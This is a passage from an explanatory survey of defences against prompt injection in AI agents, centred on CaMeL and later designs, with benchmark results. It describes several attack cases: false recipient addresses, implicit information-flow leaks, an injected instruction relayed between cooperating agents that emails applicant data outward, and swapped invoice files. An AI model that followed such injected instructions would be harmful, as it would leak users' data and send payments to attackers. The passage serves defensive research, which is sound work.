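The privileged model writes this plan before the interpreter fetches any mail, and it never receives the emails. If an email contains an instruction to forward private mail, the instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tool for sending mail. The instruction can change only the text that the quarantined model returns, which the interpreter stores as *summary*.

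The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it applies security policies written by the operator. A policy could allow step 3 because the manager's address came from a trusted source and the manager may read all three emails. If one email were confidential to the legal department, the policy could block the message.

The rules matter because an attacker can do harm without changing the plan. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example in which the plan is to read messages from a channel, extract Bob's email address and send him the time of a meeting. An attacker can redirect the email by posting a false address for Bob, without adding a step to the plan. A rule that accepts recipients only from trusted sources stops this attack, but it also blocks the email when the posted address is genuine.

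### What CaMeL guarantees

According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the guarantee is that the assistant makes only the tool calls allowed by a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted text can influence which of the plan's existing branches the assistant follows, but can't add a new one. The interpreter also enforces the operator's rules on every tool call.

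This guarantee covers any text an attacker might write. Unlike the bounds on poisoning, it doesn't require a limit on the attacker's share of the data, so even a thousand malicious emails can't add a step to the plan. It does assume that the attacker may control the contents of the mailbox but not the user's request, the tool descriptions or the rules.

A plan can still give untrusted text too much control. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a test in which the user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a plan with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose any tool. With the operator's rules turned off, an injected instruction succeeded without departing from the plan.

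CaMeL also has no mathematical proof that its interpreter tracks data correctly, and Garby and colleagues found gaps. Suppose a program sets a variable called *rich* to "true", then changes it to "false" if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never marks *rich* as depending on a secret. The program can then send an email if *rich* is "true", and the recipient learns that the balance is high. The interpreter therefore doesn't enforce its rules on every flow of information, although a stranger can't simply insert such a program, because the privileged model writes the plan from the user's request. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL plans use a restricted form of Python, whose features make strong guarantees about information flow difficult.

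### The tasks CaMeL loses

According to the summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark while keeping task performance comparable. Later tests with CaMeL's rules turned on showed a large loss in task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's released code and ran it on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw's own system completed 59, with a low rate of successful attacks.

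Garby and colleagues measured the effect of the rules separately by running AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times with each of two language models. CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with one model and 34 with the other when the rules were off, and 18 with each when they were on.

With the rules off, attacks succeeded in only 5 of the 622 attacked runs that finished, and with the rules on, none succeeded. The low success rate with the rules off doesn't show that an operator can do without them. About two thirds of the attacks in this test needed a tool call that the plan for the user's task would never contain, so a fixed plan was usually enough to stop them. An attacker who knew the design would instead change a value the plan already uses, such as the account number on an invoice, and the rules are there to stop that attack.

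CaMeL also causes some tasks to fail when no rules are in force, partly because the privileged model must write code to handle data it hasn't seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this effect on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four others. Running CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five language models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Better models may reduce this loss further, but they can't remove the loss caused by the rules, because an address from a stranger's email remains untrusted however capable the model is.

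### Later designs

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft reduced the loss with FIDES, which restricts the format of the quarantined model's answers. Suppose a user wants the assistant to accept an invitation only if the email mentions a free lunch. The quarantined model can answer only "yes" or "no", so the attacker controls a single bit, and the operator's rule may allow the assistant to act on it. A free-text answer could contain a whole instruction, so the rule can reject it. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo and completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic design when both used GPT-4o. Its confidentiality guarantee covers data that the assistant passes on directly, but not what an observer can infer from which tools it calls.

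*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) deals with assistants that remember earlier requests. For example, a user might ask the assistant on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number, then tell it on Tuesday to pay the invoice. SPA labels the stored invoice as untrusted and checks the complete plan against its rules before calling any tool. In tests with one standard attack on AgentDojo, no injection succeeded. But the checks reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 53.0 to 29.0 percent, mainly because many legitimate tasks require acting on outside information.

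Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori on a programming language whose security properties they proved with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Their main theorem, called noninterference, is that changing data an observer isn't allowed to see doesn't change the probabilities of what the observer does see, apart from whether the program finishes. A similar theorem covers the influence of untrusted data on trusted values. To keep the agent useful, a plan can endorse an untrusted value, which means treating it as trusted for a particular purpose. The model must choose these exceptions before it sees any outside data.

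*Kairos* (2026) checks the effects of an agent's actions at the boundary between the agent and the outside world. When it blocks an injected action, it tells the agent to continue with the rest of the user's request. An agent using Kairos completed about as many harmless tasks as an undefended agent, but some attacks succeeded.

The systems in the table ran on different models and sets of tasks, so figures are comparable only within a row. The last column shows results for CaMeL and SPA without the flow checks, and for Kairos without any defense.

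| System | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed | Completed without the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, banking tasks | 0% | 37.5% | 66.7% |
| SPA | 0% | 29.0% | 53.0% |
| Randori, banking tasks | 0.5% | 75.0% | not reported |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 82.7% |

A guarantee for one assistant can also fail when several work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without additional rules, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. They hid an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents treated the instruction as data, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent trusted the whole request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

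Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the extra protection lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

### False summaries and dishonest invoices

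None of these guarantees ensures that a summary is true. In the Project X example, a malicious email could cause the quarantined model to write that a supplier has changed its bank account. The assistant would follow its plan, the rules would allow the message, and the manager might pay the attacker. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails with hidden instructions, designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants. Such an instruction can work without triggering a tool call if it persuades the user to act.

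A similar problem arises when the user tells the assistant to act on a document. Across three language models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user asked the assistant to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. A rule based on where data came from can't distinguish a genuine request from a fraudulent one if both arrive by the same route. When Garby and colleagues removed the agent's ability to endorse untrusted data, the attack failed, but Randori could no longer do some legitimate tasks. With one model, it completed 30 of 48 harmless runs instead of 36. Garby and colleagues report that the same attack succeeded against CaMeL in its original evaluation, and that CaMeL's designers consider it outside their threat model.

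### Proof about the system or about the model

Kloft and Laskov asked for proof that learning algorithms resist abuse, but CaMeL includes no such proof. It treats the language model as a black box, and its quarantined model may be as easy to mislead as any other. Girrens and Wang likewise exclude failures of the model itself from the threats SPA covers. Ball and colleagues argue that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment, and conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe.

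An operator's claim is about the whole system, and might be that no email can make the assistant send mail to an address from an untrusted source. That claim can hold even if every email misleads the model. Garby and colleagues proved that, for plans without endorsements, Randori's rules hold even if an attacker controls the model that writes the plan. The developer still has to label the data sources correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. Kloft and Laskov's analysis of rejected requests also relied on a rule outside the learning algorithm, the operator's limit on false positives.

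This reply works for actions that a simple rule can check. A rule about recipients or data sources cannot determine whether a summary is accurate, because that depends on what the emails mean. An operator who promises accurate summaries is making a claim about the model, and so far can support it only with measured error rates.
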